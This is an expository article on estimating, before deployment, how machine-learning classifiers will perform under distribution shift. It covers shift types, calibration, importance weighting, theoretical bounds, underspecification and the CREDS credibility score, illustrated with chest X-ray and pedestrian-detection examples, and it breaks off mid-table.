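# Predicting Before Deployment Where a Machine-Learning Model Will Fail on Unfamiliar Data

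## What it means to predict a failure before deployment

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples, and its developers usually test it on further examples from the same collection. The test result predicts later performance well only if the later inputs follow the same distribution, and very often they do not. Predicting a failure before deployment means estimating, before the classifier handles any live cases, how badly it will do on the new inputs or which of them it will get wrong. The estimate helps people decide whether to use the classifier at all and which cases to leave to humans. Run-time detection, a related technique, works after deployment by scoring each live input as it arrives and flagging those that look unfamiliar.

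Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They tested each network on new patients from its own hospital, on patients from the other hospital, and on images from a third system in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. The NIH network scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana, but this is weak evidence that their performance held up there, because only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images were pneumonia cases.

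Suppose a second hospital is about to start using the Mount Sinai network. The source data are the images its developers used to train and test it, together with any other data from the same distribution. The deployment data are the images the network will process at the second hospital. Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution from the source data.

### How the deployment data can differ

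If X is an image and Y is its correct label, their joint distribution is the product of P(X), how often each sort of image turns up, and P(Y|X), how often each label is correct for that sort of image. The common kinds of shift differ in which of the two changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the second hospital may own different scanners or treat more women. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) study both of these shifts, among others, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* reports that X-ray classifiers could generalize to another institution, with some loss of performance, when its devices had the same type of response function (roughly, how a detector turns exposure into brightness), but not when the type was different.

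Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same image now deserves a different label. Hospitals can differ in what they record as pneumonia, and researchers can differ in how they extract the record. In the data of Zech and colleagues, curators labelled the Indiana images by reading the radiology reports, while language-processing software labelled the other two sets. Concept shift can also occur over time. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of COVID-19, when admissions moved sharply towards high-risk patients and upset models of hospital occupancy. Part of that change also looks like covariate shift, since one event can involve both. When the new images resemble nothing in the source data, the idea of concept shift no longer applies, because there is no old label to compare with the new one. *General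 Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes this point formally, stating that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where the two sets of inputs do not overlap.

In subpopulation shift, the source and deployment data contain the same groups in different proportions, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on in the source data and β₁, β₂ and so on in deployment. Among the portable Mount Sinai scans with a recorded department, 2,235 of 31,076, or 7%, came from the emergency department. If a hospital used the network mainly on emergency patients, such scans would become the majority. The standard research example is CelebA, a set of face photographs in which blond men make up 1% of the data, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). *Change is Hard* (2023) also includes cases where an attribute is entirely absent from training, though strictly that introduces a new group rather than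 reweighting existing ones. Roschewitz and colleagues classify subpopulation shift as covariate shift because a different mix of patients changes what the images look like.

A change in how common the disease is, known as label shift or prevalence shift, doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images. Suppose a certain shadow shows up in 80% of pneumonia images and 10% of the others at both hospitals. By Bayes' rule, an image with the shadow has an 81% chance of being pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 9% chance at NIH. The disease looks the same at both hospitals, so P(X|Y) is unchanged, but P(Y|X) differs greatly, which makes this a concept shift by definition. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) accordingly defines label shift with P(X|Y) held fixed. Roschewitz and colleagues define it with P(Y|X)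 held fixed, which is compatible with the other definition only where the image determines the diagnosis with certainty.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier usually gives each possible label a probability. Its confidence is the probability of the label it picks. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier labels 100 images with confidence 0.9 each, about 90 of the labels are correct.

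Calibration matters here because developers can use a calibrated model's average confidence on the second hospital's images to estimate its accuracy there without labels. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that the raw confidence of modern networks is too high, which makes the accuracy estimate too high as well. Developers correct the confidence using labelled source data. One common method divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, called the temperature, chosen so that average confidence matches measured accuracy on that data.

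A single constant treats all labels alike, which is a problem when one label is rare. Networks tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, so a correction fitted to all the data together can, according to Li and colleagues, widen the gap between the classes. Their method fits a separate parameter for each class. A network that is well calibrated on data from one site may also be poorly calibrated at another. Zech and colleagues plotted predicted risk against observed frequency across their hospitals, where a slope of 1 would mean that the two rise at the same rate. The slopes ranged from 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH to 10.4 for the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai.

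### What is in hand before launch

How much we can learn about the second hospital depends on the data it shares. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the research by whether evaluators have no deployment data, unlabelled data, or labelled data.

With no deployment data, an evaluator can examine only the model and its source data. She can distort or reweight the Mount Sinai images and see where performance drops, or check for general properties that researchers associate with robustness, such as stability under small changes. These tests may reveal weaknesses, for example that the network stays accurate on darker images but not on blurred ones. They cannot give its accuracy at the second hospital, because they use no information about that hospital.

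An unlabelled sample, such as a thousand X-rays without diagnoses from the new hospital's archive, shows how the inputs differ and allows an estimate of accuracy. One estimate is the model's average confidence on the sample. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes another method, importance weighting. It gives each labelled source image more weight the more common its kind is in the new sample, then measures performance on the reweighted source data. If portable scans have twice the share at the new hospital, each portable scan from Mount Sinai counts double. The method commonly assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. If radiologists at the new hospital applied a stricter standard for pneumonia, the unlabelled images would look the same and the estimate would not change.

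A few labelled examples can reveal such a change because the network can be tested on them directly, but the resulting estimates are imprecise. If the network is right on 85 of 100 random images, a 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 78% to 92%. At a prevalence of 1.2%, those 100 images contain about one case of pneumonia, which is too few to estimate the share of cases the network catches. Labels also tend to come from a skewed selection of patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats this as a central obstacle to evaluating a clinical model for a new hospital, because outcomes exist only for patients whom earlier clinical decisions selected. If doctors confirm pneumonia only in patients they already suspected of having it, the labelled examples represent those patients and not everyone who gets an X-ray.

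### What one may want predicted

The obvious quantity to predict is average accuracy, the share of the second hospital's images that the network will classify correctly. Li and colleagues also estimate other overall measures, including sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model detects.

A hospital choosing among several models may need only their predicted ranking, not a predicted score for each. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six image models for pneumonia detection on a collection from an institution absent from the models' training data, without using any labels from that collection. When each model had a small classifier trained on source labels, the predicted order matched the true one with a rank correlation of 0.943 for each of three source datasets. (Rank correlation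 runs from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one; with six models, 0.943 means that one pair of neighbours is swapped.) Ranking the models by their score on held-out source data gave 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829, so the method added little when source labels were plentiful. With only 50 held-out labels, the method did better than this baseline for all three sources, though for the largest source the correlations were only 0.683 and 0.605. The trial was small, covering six models, one disease and one target collection.

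A correct ranking of models also doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that predict performance on unfamiliar data, distinguishes ranking models from estimating their accuracy. A few of the methods it compares estimate accuracy itself, while the rest produce a score that only has to rise and fall with accuracy.

An average can be exactly right and still hide a group on which the model fails. Take 1,000 images at the second hospital, 70 of them from the emergency department, and suppose that the network reads 90% of the ward images correctly and 60% of the emergency ones:

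| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards | 930 | 837 | 90% |
| Emergency | 70 | 42 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 879 | 87.9% |

An evaluator who forecast 87.9% accuracy would have been exactly right, but the network would still misread 28 of the 70 emergency patients. At a hospital where half the images came from emergency patients, the same network would score 75%. Rare diseases are a more extreme example. If 1.2% of images show pneumonia, a program that always answers "no pneumonia" is 98.8% accurate but misses every case.

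Zech and colleagues found a real example of this problem when they trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH together. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled figure includes many comparisons between a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai, where the disease was common, and a healthy image from NIH, where it was rare. A network can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of images from either site, and a rule that ignored the X-ray and scored each patient by the hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861. On images from Indiana, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, the jointly trained network's AUC fell to 0.815.

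A third target is the group on which the model will fail. The usual summary is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the groups in the test data. It covers only groups that someone has defined.

Predicting which patients' images the network will misread is harder still. A method can estimate average accuracy correctly without identifying individual errors. If a network had the same confidence, 0.879, in every one of the thousand images above, its average confidence would match its accuracy exactly, but the confidence scores would not help find the 121 errors.

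Finally, the worst case is the lowest performance across all the deployment distributions considered possible. It depends heavily on which distributions are included. With the two accuracies in the table, the worst case is 60% if the share of emergency patients has no limit, and 81% if that share can never exceed 30%. Including unrealistic distributions can therefore make the worst case lower than the model's accuracy would be at any real hospital.

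### Three meanings of "credibility"

Researchers also score predictions and models for "credibility", and they use the word for quantities that have little in common.

For Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*, predicting a failure means judging the credibility of a single prediction at run time. Their software, Prom, flags doubtful outputs of models that analyse computer code. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that scores how strange a new input looks to the model and compares that score with those of labelled examples held back from training. The credibility of a prediction is the proportion of held-back examples with the predicted label that look at least as strange as the new input. If the same method were applied to X-rays and the network predicted pneumonia, but only 6 of 200 held-back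 pneumonia images looked at least as strange as the new one, the credibility would be 0.03 and the prediction suspect. Prom also computes a "confidence" from the number of labels that remain plausible, which is not the probability usually called confidence.

Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro (2020), in *Trust but Verify*, also judge a single prediction, but they need no training data or held-out data. Their method changes the input to fit all the classes better at once, up to the point where the added distance from the original would outweigh any further improvement in fit. The fit at that point gives each class a number, and these numbers form a "credibility profile" that ranks the classes from most to least believable.

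In *PLSP (Pre-hoc Liminal Space Profiling)*, Bansal, Raman and colleagues (2026) use "credibility" to mean a whole model's ability to generalise. Their score, CREDS, measures how closely the distribution of each input feature in new data matches the training data, and gives more weight to the features the model relies on. They intend it for use before launch and state that it is "not a performance score", so a CREDS of 0.9 does not predict 90% accuracy. It is also not on the same scale as a Prom credibility of 0.9, which describes a single input.

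## What must be assumed before any prediction is possible

Suppose an evaluator has the Mount Sinai network, the labelled images its developers used, and a thousand X-rays from the second hospital without diagnoses. She still can't work out the network's accuracy at the second hospital unless she assumes something about how the new X-rays relate to their correct diagnoses. Better methods and larger unlabelled samples don't remove this requirement.

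### Two worlds with the same data

Two possible worlds could have the same images and labels from Mount Sinai and the same thousand images from the second hospital, but different correct diagnoses for those thousand images. If the network gets 900 of them right in one world, and every correct diagnosis is the opposite in the other, it gets only 100 right there.

Any method for estimating accuracy receives the same network, labelled source data and unlabelled deployment images in both worlds, so it returns the same number in both. An estimate of 90% is exactly right in one world and 80 points too high in the other, while an estimate of 50% is wrong by 40 points in each. No estimate has a worst-case error below 40 points, because the distances from any number to 90 and to 10 add up to at least 80, so one of them must be 40 or more. Choosing the estimate at random doesn't help, since the average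 errors in the two worlds still add up to at least 80. More unlabelled images don't help either, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

No real hospital reverses every diagnosis, and the possible error in the estimate shrinks as the evaluator rules out such extremes. Suppose she knows that the network would get 900 of the 1,000 images right by Mount Sinai's diagnostic standard, and is sure that the second hospital's standard differs on at most 100 of the 1,000. The true accuracy then lies between 80% and 100%, so an estimate of 90% is off by at most 10 points. But the limit of 100 images comes from her knowledge of hospitals, not from the data.

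Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assumed an evaluator who knows the source distribution exactly, including its labels, and how often each input occurs in deployment. She can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge and her assumptions leave a single possible P(Y|X) for deployment, in which case she can calculate it. If two versions of P(Y|X), A and B, remain possible, she cannot determine the accuracy of a classifier that answers "healthy" wherever pneumonia is more likely under A than under B, and "pneumonia" wherever it is less likely. This classifier makes more errors under A than under B, and she cannot tell which version is true.

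The proof relies on being free to choose the classifier. A particular network might be equally accurate under both versions, so an assumption about the classifier can sometimes replace an assumption about the shift.

Narrowing the shift to two familiar kinds may still not be enough. Take the shadow from the earlier example, which appears in 80% of pneumonia images and 10% of the others, and a simple classifier that diagnoses pneumonia whenever it finds the shadow. If half the source images show pneumonia, the classifier is 85% accurate on them. Now suppose that 24% of the second hospital's images have the shadow, compared with 45% of the source images. The evaluator could explain the drop in two ways:

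| Assumption | Pneumonia at the second hospital | Accuracy | Share of pneumonia cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: P(X\|Y) is unchanged | 20% | 88.0% | 80% |
| Covariate shift: P(Y\|X) is unchanged | 35% | 83.5% | 61% |

One assumption implies that accuracy rises and the other that it falls, and the unlabelled images cannot be used to tell which assumption is correct. Garg and colleagues construct a similar example from two bell curves and conclude that no method can be consistently right under both covariate shift and label shift.

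### What covariate shift with overlap buys

Under covariate shift the evaluator can reuse the source labels through importance weighting. She also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input found in deployment also occurs in the source data. Each labelled source example x then counts in proportion to

w(x) = P_deployment(x) / P_source(x).

Consider a classifier that detects pedestrians in photographs from a car's camera. Its source data are mostly daytime photographs, but the car will spend half its time driving at night:

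| | Source share | Deployment share | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 95% |
| Night | 10% | 50% | 5 | 60% |

Accuracy on the source data is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. Using the deployment shares instead gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, which the evaluator can calculate without labelling any deployment photographs.

Weighting the photographs this way makes the estimate less precise. In a test set of 1,000 photographs, the 100 night photographs carry half the total weight, so a few chance results among them move the estimate a lot. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360. If only 1% of the source photographs had been taken at night, it would be about 40.

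The formula uses only the weights, so its result is slightly optimistic in this example, where accuracy is also more variable at night. A 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 73% to 82%, as it would with roughly 280 labelled deployment photographs. With 1,000 such photographs, the interval would run from about 75% to 80%.

If deployment also includes fog, which never occurs in the source data, the weight for a foggy photograph would require division by zero, and there is no labelled foggy photograph to apply it to. The classifier might be right on every foggy photograph or on none. If deployment is 40% day, 40% night and 20% fog, the day and night photographs contribute 62 percentage points of accuracy and the foggy ones contribute between 0 and 20, so the evaluator can conclude only that accuracy lies between 62% and 82%.

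Weighting by day and night also assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same. If the night photographs in the source data show lit streets and the car will drive on unlit roads, the 60% may not hold. The evaluator can define narrower groups, such as lit and unlit roads, but each then contains fewer labelled examples. If the groups are so narrow that each photograph is its own group, the source data contain no match for a deployment photograph. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) points out that when the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the source and deployment samples, and almost any labelling of the deployment data is then consistent with covariate shift.

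They illustrate this with points on a line. Suppose the source data consist of 1,000 odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the deployment data are the 1,000 even-numbered points between them. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of each set, so the two sets are nearly identical by that measure. The deployment labels could still all be 0 or all be 1. Covariate shift holds either way, because no point belongs to both sets. Giving each even-numbered point a tiny probability in the source data would technically create overlap, but a sample of ordinary size would still contain none of them.

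Another pair of tasks in the same work covers the case where the inputs overlap but the labels change. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and a classifier may only choose a cutoff, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. In one version, the source labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 from there to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The best cutoff is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth. If all the deployment inputs come from that top tenth, importance weighting predicts an accuracy of 0%. This is correct if the labels there are still 1, but if they have changed to 0, the accuracy is 100%. Ben-David and colleagues were concerned with training, which has the same ambiguity. Retraining on the reweighted data takes the deployment error from 100% to 0% if the labels are still 1, but from 0% to 100% if they have changed.

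### The Ben-David bound

Theorists have also looked for a limit on deployment error that holds without assuming covariate shift. The best-known result comes from Shai Ben-David and his co-authors, who published a version in 2006. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives it in this form, for any classifier h in a class H:

deployment error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d + λ

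The class H contains all the classifiers under consideration, such as every setting of a given network's weights. The terms on the right are:

- **Source error** is the share of source examples that h gets wrong. The evaluator can measure it on held-out data.
- **The divergence, d,** compares the two sets of inputs. For each pair of classifiers in H, take the share of inputs on which they disagree, once for the source data and once for deployment. The largest difference between those two shares, over all pairs, is ½ d. It involves no correct labels, so the evaluator can estimate it from unlabelled samples.
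- **The joint error, λ,** is the lowest total of source error and deployment error that any single classifier in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree in deployment at most ½ d more often than on the source data. On the source data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

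The bound is loose for the car's classifier. The source error is 8.5%. If H contains two classifiers that agree on every daytime photograph and disagree on every night one, they disagree on 10% of the source data and 50% of the deployment data, so ½ d is at least 40 points. The upper bound on the deployment error is therefore at least 48.5% plus λ, while importance weighting gives an estimate of 22.5%. In practice, the bound is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting the error.

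The bound's main difficulty is λ, which cannot be measured without deployment labels because it includes an error rate on the deployment data. In the example of the odd and even points, let H again contain only cutoffs. The divergence is then close to zero, and a classifier that always answers 0 makes no source errors. The evaluator has the same data whether the even points are all labelled 0 or all labelled 1. In the first case λ is 0 and the bound correctly guarantees almost no deployment error, but in the second λ is 0.999 and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

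She could allow a richer class, including a classifier that outputs 0 on odd points and 1 on even ones. That classifier fits both datasets in the second case, so λ falls to 0. But it differs from "always 0" on every deployment point and on no source point, which raises ½ d to its maximum of 1. A class flexible enough to fit any deployment labels also tends to increase the measured distance between the two sets of inputs.

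Researchers have tried to remove or avoid λ. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a bound that replaces it with a cross-domain error, roughly how badly the correct labelling rule for one dataset performs on the other. That error still depends on the deployment labels. Other researchers train a network so that its internal features look alike for source and deployment inputs, which reduces the divergence. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample showing that matching features and a small source error don't guarantee good performance in deployment.

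Assuming covariate shift is not enough either. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a small divergence and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed, but that covariate shift cannot replace either one. If only one is small, then any learning method will, on some tasks that satisfy covariate shift, have at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong on at least half the deployment inputs. These theorems concern training a classifier rather than estimating its accuracy, but their proofs use the same argument, in which two labellings fit the same data.

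### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Where the source data provide no evidence, as with fog, training also does not determine how the classifier will behave. Two networks with the same test score may give quite different answers there. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out source data. Which of these models it returns is more or less arbitrary and can depend, for example, on the random numbers that set the network's starting weights.

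Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. Early case counts fit both pairs equally well. But if nobody is immune at the start, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 23% with the first pair and about 40% with the second.

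To look for the same effect in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of Big Transfer, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection. They then tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets:

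| Test images | ResNet-50 | Big Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. On pixelated images, a copy one standard deviation above the average would beat a copy one standard deviation below it by nearly 5 points, though the two might be indistinguishable on ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images was little help in picking the better copy, since its correlations with accuracy on distorted images were weak and their 95% intervals all included zero.

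Still, most of the drop in score was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's score by about 56 points on average, far more than the differences between copies, and the copies' scores also differed little on ObjectNet. An evaluator who knew the average drop could have predicted any one copy's drop reasonably well, but could not have used it to rank the copies. The larger network performed much better under every distortion, but its copies varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed.

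D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies with different random starting weights and tested them on a type of camera not used in training. Performance varied more on that camera than on the standard test set, although only 287 images came from the new camera. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. An accuracy estimate based on average confidence could therefore be good for one copy and poor for another. If developers retrain a model with a new seed, an evaluation of the old copy may not apply to the new one.

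### Assumptions and signs of trouble

All methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data depend on assumptions of this kind. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) proves that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the model is calibrated on the deployment data. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025), which tests for a drop in accuracy, acknowledges that nobody can ensure such calibration without assumptions about how the source and deployment distributions differ. Pouget and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume, for example, that the deployment data consist of subpopulations of the source data.

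Another approach is to train additional models and count how often they disagree with the original. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains that this works if the additional models agree with the original where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. If they make the same mistakes as the original, the estimated accuracy is too high.

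The table lists the main assumptions. Several of the warning signs appear only in a small labelled sample from deployment, and the absence of a sign doesn't prove that an assumption holds.

| Assumption | What it allows | A sign that it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Source and deployment data follow the same distribution | Using the ordinary test score as the forecast | A classifier can tell source inputs from deployment inputs |
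| Covariate shift with overlap | Reweighting source results by input | Deployment inputs have no counterpart in the source data, or experts now label similar inputs differently |
| Label shift: each class looks the same but its share changes | Estimating the new class shares, then reweighting by class | Images of the same disease look different, for example because of a new scanner |
| Only the shares of known groups change | Combining each group's accuracy with its new share | A new group appears, or accuracy within a group changes |
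| The model is calibrated on the deployment data | Using average confidence as the accuracy estimate, as Kivimäki and colleagues show | Confidence and accuracy differ in a small labelled sample |
| Additional models don't share the original's mistakes | Estimating errors from disagreement, as Chen and colleagues do | The models agree on labelled examples that they all get wrong |
| The divergence and the joint error are both small | An upper limit on deployment error | No classifier in the class does well on labelled samples from both datasets |
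| Models with equal test scores behave alike | Applying one copy's evaluation to a retrained copy | Copies with different random seeds diverge under stress tests |

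## Scoring a model against a known dataset: the credibility score CREDS

Suppose the second hospital has already shared its images. A simple way to judge whether the Mount Sinai network will work there is to measure how much the new images differ from the training images and treat a large difference as a warning. This method also relies on an assumption, which is that a model does worse the further its inputs are from its training data. Bansal and colleagues propose a version of this method called CREDS, a score that weights each feature by its importance to the model.

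### Kullback-Leibler divergence

CREDS builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For new data with distribution p and training data with distribution q, it is

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ) dx.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the same importance weight that corrects a test score for covariate shift, so the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the weights over the deployment data. For the car whose share of night driving rises from 10% to 50%, the weights are 0.56 for day and 5 for night, and their natural logarithms are −0.59 and 1.61. Since deployment is half day and half night, the divergence is the simple average of the two logarithms, 0.51. The divergence is never negative, and it would be 0 if the shares had stayed the same, because both weights would be 1 and both logarithms 0.

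The KL divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. For the car, it is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. The divergence from A to C can also be larger than the divergences from A to B and from B to C added together. In *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) work out how large both discrepancies can be for normal distributions (bell curves). They prove that the asymmetry is slight when the divergence is small. For example, if the divergence is 0.01 in one direction, it is at most 0.012 in the other.

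When the new data include something that the training data lack, such as fog, q(x) is zero for those inputs and the divergence is infinite. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that even a tiny change can make the divergence arbitrarily large, because an attack on a model's inputs can leave the altered inputs geometrically close to the originals but with no overlap between the two sets.

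### From divergence to credibility

Bansal and colleagues avoid infinite values by assuming that each feature follows a normal distribution within each class. (A feature is one of the numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of a region of an image.) Two normal distributions overlap everywhere, so the divergence between them is finite, and it depends only on their means and standard deviations. The calculation has five steps:

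1. For feature k and class j, find the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ in the training data, and the mean μᵥ and standard deviation σᵥ in the new data.
2. Compute the divergence: D = ln(σₜ/σᵥ) + (σᵥ² + (μᵥ − μₜ)²) / (2σₜ²) − ½.
3. Turn it into a credibility, exp(−D). This is 1 if nothing has changed and approaches 0 as the change grows.
4. Multiply each feature's credibility by the importance of that feature to the model, and add up the results. The total is the credibility of class j.
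5. Average over the classes, giving each class a weight equal to its share of the training examples. The result is CREDS.

The formula in step 2 is the one to implement, because the general definition that precedes it in the paper inverts the ratio inside the logarithm. As written, that definition would make every credibility 1 or more.

Suppose a class has two features, and one of them moves by one standard deviation while its spread stays the same. Then D = 0 + (1 + 1)/2 − ½ = 0.5, and the credibility is exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The other feature hasn't changed, so its credibility is 1. The class credibility depends on which feature the model relies on:

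| | Credibility | Importance in model A | Importance in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature that moved | 0.607 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Feature that did not move | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Class credibility** | | **0.725** | **0.882** |

If this class makes up a quarter of the training examples and the other classes haven't changed, model A's CREDS is 0.25 × 0.725 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.931.

Credibility falls quickly as a feature's mean moves further, to 0.135 at two standard deviations and 0.011 at three. If the mean stays the same but the spread doubles, credibility is 0.446. If the spread halves instead, it is 0.727. The higher score for halving is reasonable because narrower data mostly stay within the range of the training examples.

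Assuming normal distributions discards everything about a feature except its mean and standard deviation. For example, half the training photographs of pedestrians might have brightness −1 (night) and half +1 (day), while the deployment photographs all come from dawn and dusk, with brightness normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the feature's credibility is 1, although most of the new photographs have a brightness that never occurred in training. Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that changes in mean and variance often affect a model most, even when the true distributions are not normal.

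### How feature importance enters

Bansal and colleagues scored random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on the label. Each tree repeatedly splits the training examples, using the value of one feature at a time. The usual measure of a feature's importance adds up how well its splits separate the classes. NeuroData's *Oblique Random Forests*, a guide to forest software, describes these importances as positive numbers that sum to 1. Because the importances sum to 1 and no credibility is above 1, CREDS cannot exceed 1.

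Weighting features by importance addresses a weakness of ordinary comparisons between datasets, which do not relate a shift to its effect on the model. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) had already raised this objection in *Explanation Shift*. In one of their examples, the third of three features is unrelated to the label. When that feature changes, a statistical test on the inputs raises an alarm even though the model's behaviour stays the same. In CREDS, a feature with zero importance cannot lower the score.

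This works only if the importances are right. NeuroData warns that the usual ones are computed from the training data, so they may not show which features help on other data, and that they favour features with many distinct values. In an example of the second problem from the software library scikit-learn, a forest ranks a column of random numbers among the most important features. A shift in that column would lower CREDS even though the column is irrelevant to the prediction. NeuroData recommends permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance drops when one feature's values are shuffled, as an alternative without these flaws. Bansal and colleagues say only that they took the importances from the model. They also use a single set of importances for all classes, so a feature that helps a forest only to separate 3s from 8s has the same weight in the credibility of the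 digit 1 as in that of 3 or 8.

Because CREDS applies the exponential before averaging, no feature can lower the score by more than its importance, however far it moves. Many small shifts don't accumulate either. If 49 independent features each move by one standard deviation, CREDS is 0.607, the same as for a model with a single feature that moves that far, although a simple classifier could then identify which dataset an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. The divergence of all 49 features taken together would be 24.5, and exp(−24.5) is practically zero. An advantage of averaging is that it keeps scores for 49 features and for 64 features on the same scale.

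### Results on five image collections

Bansal and colleagues used five well-known image collections with between 500 and 90,000 training samples. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and STL-10 contain photographs of animals and vehicles, and CINIC-10 includes the CIFAR-10 images. They reduced each digit image to 49 features and each of the other photographs to 64, trained a forest on each collection, and scored it on the test images of its own collection and on related collections:

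| Trained on | CREDS on its own collection | CREDS on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.971 | SVHN 0.458 |
| SVHN | 0.986 | MNIST 0.444 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | CINIC-10 0.940, STL-10 0.892 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.999 | CIFAR-10 0.942, STL-10 0.940 |
| STL-10 | 0.997 | CINIC-10 0.939, CIFAR-10 0.894 |

The order is plausible because every collection resembles itself most, the two kinds of digits differ a lot, and CIFAR-10 is closer to the collection that contains its images than to STL-10. Smaller differences are less reliable. Bansal and colleagues discuss why the score from SVHN to MNIST is slightly lower than the score from MNIST to SVHN, but the gap is 0.014 and each score has a standard deviation above 0.08.

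They also added increasing amounts of random noise to the images of each model's own collection:

| Collection | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
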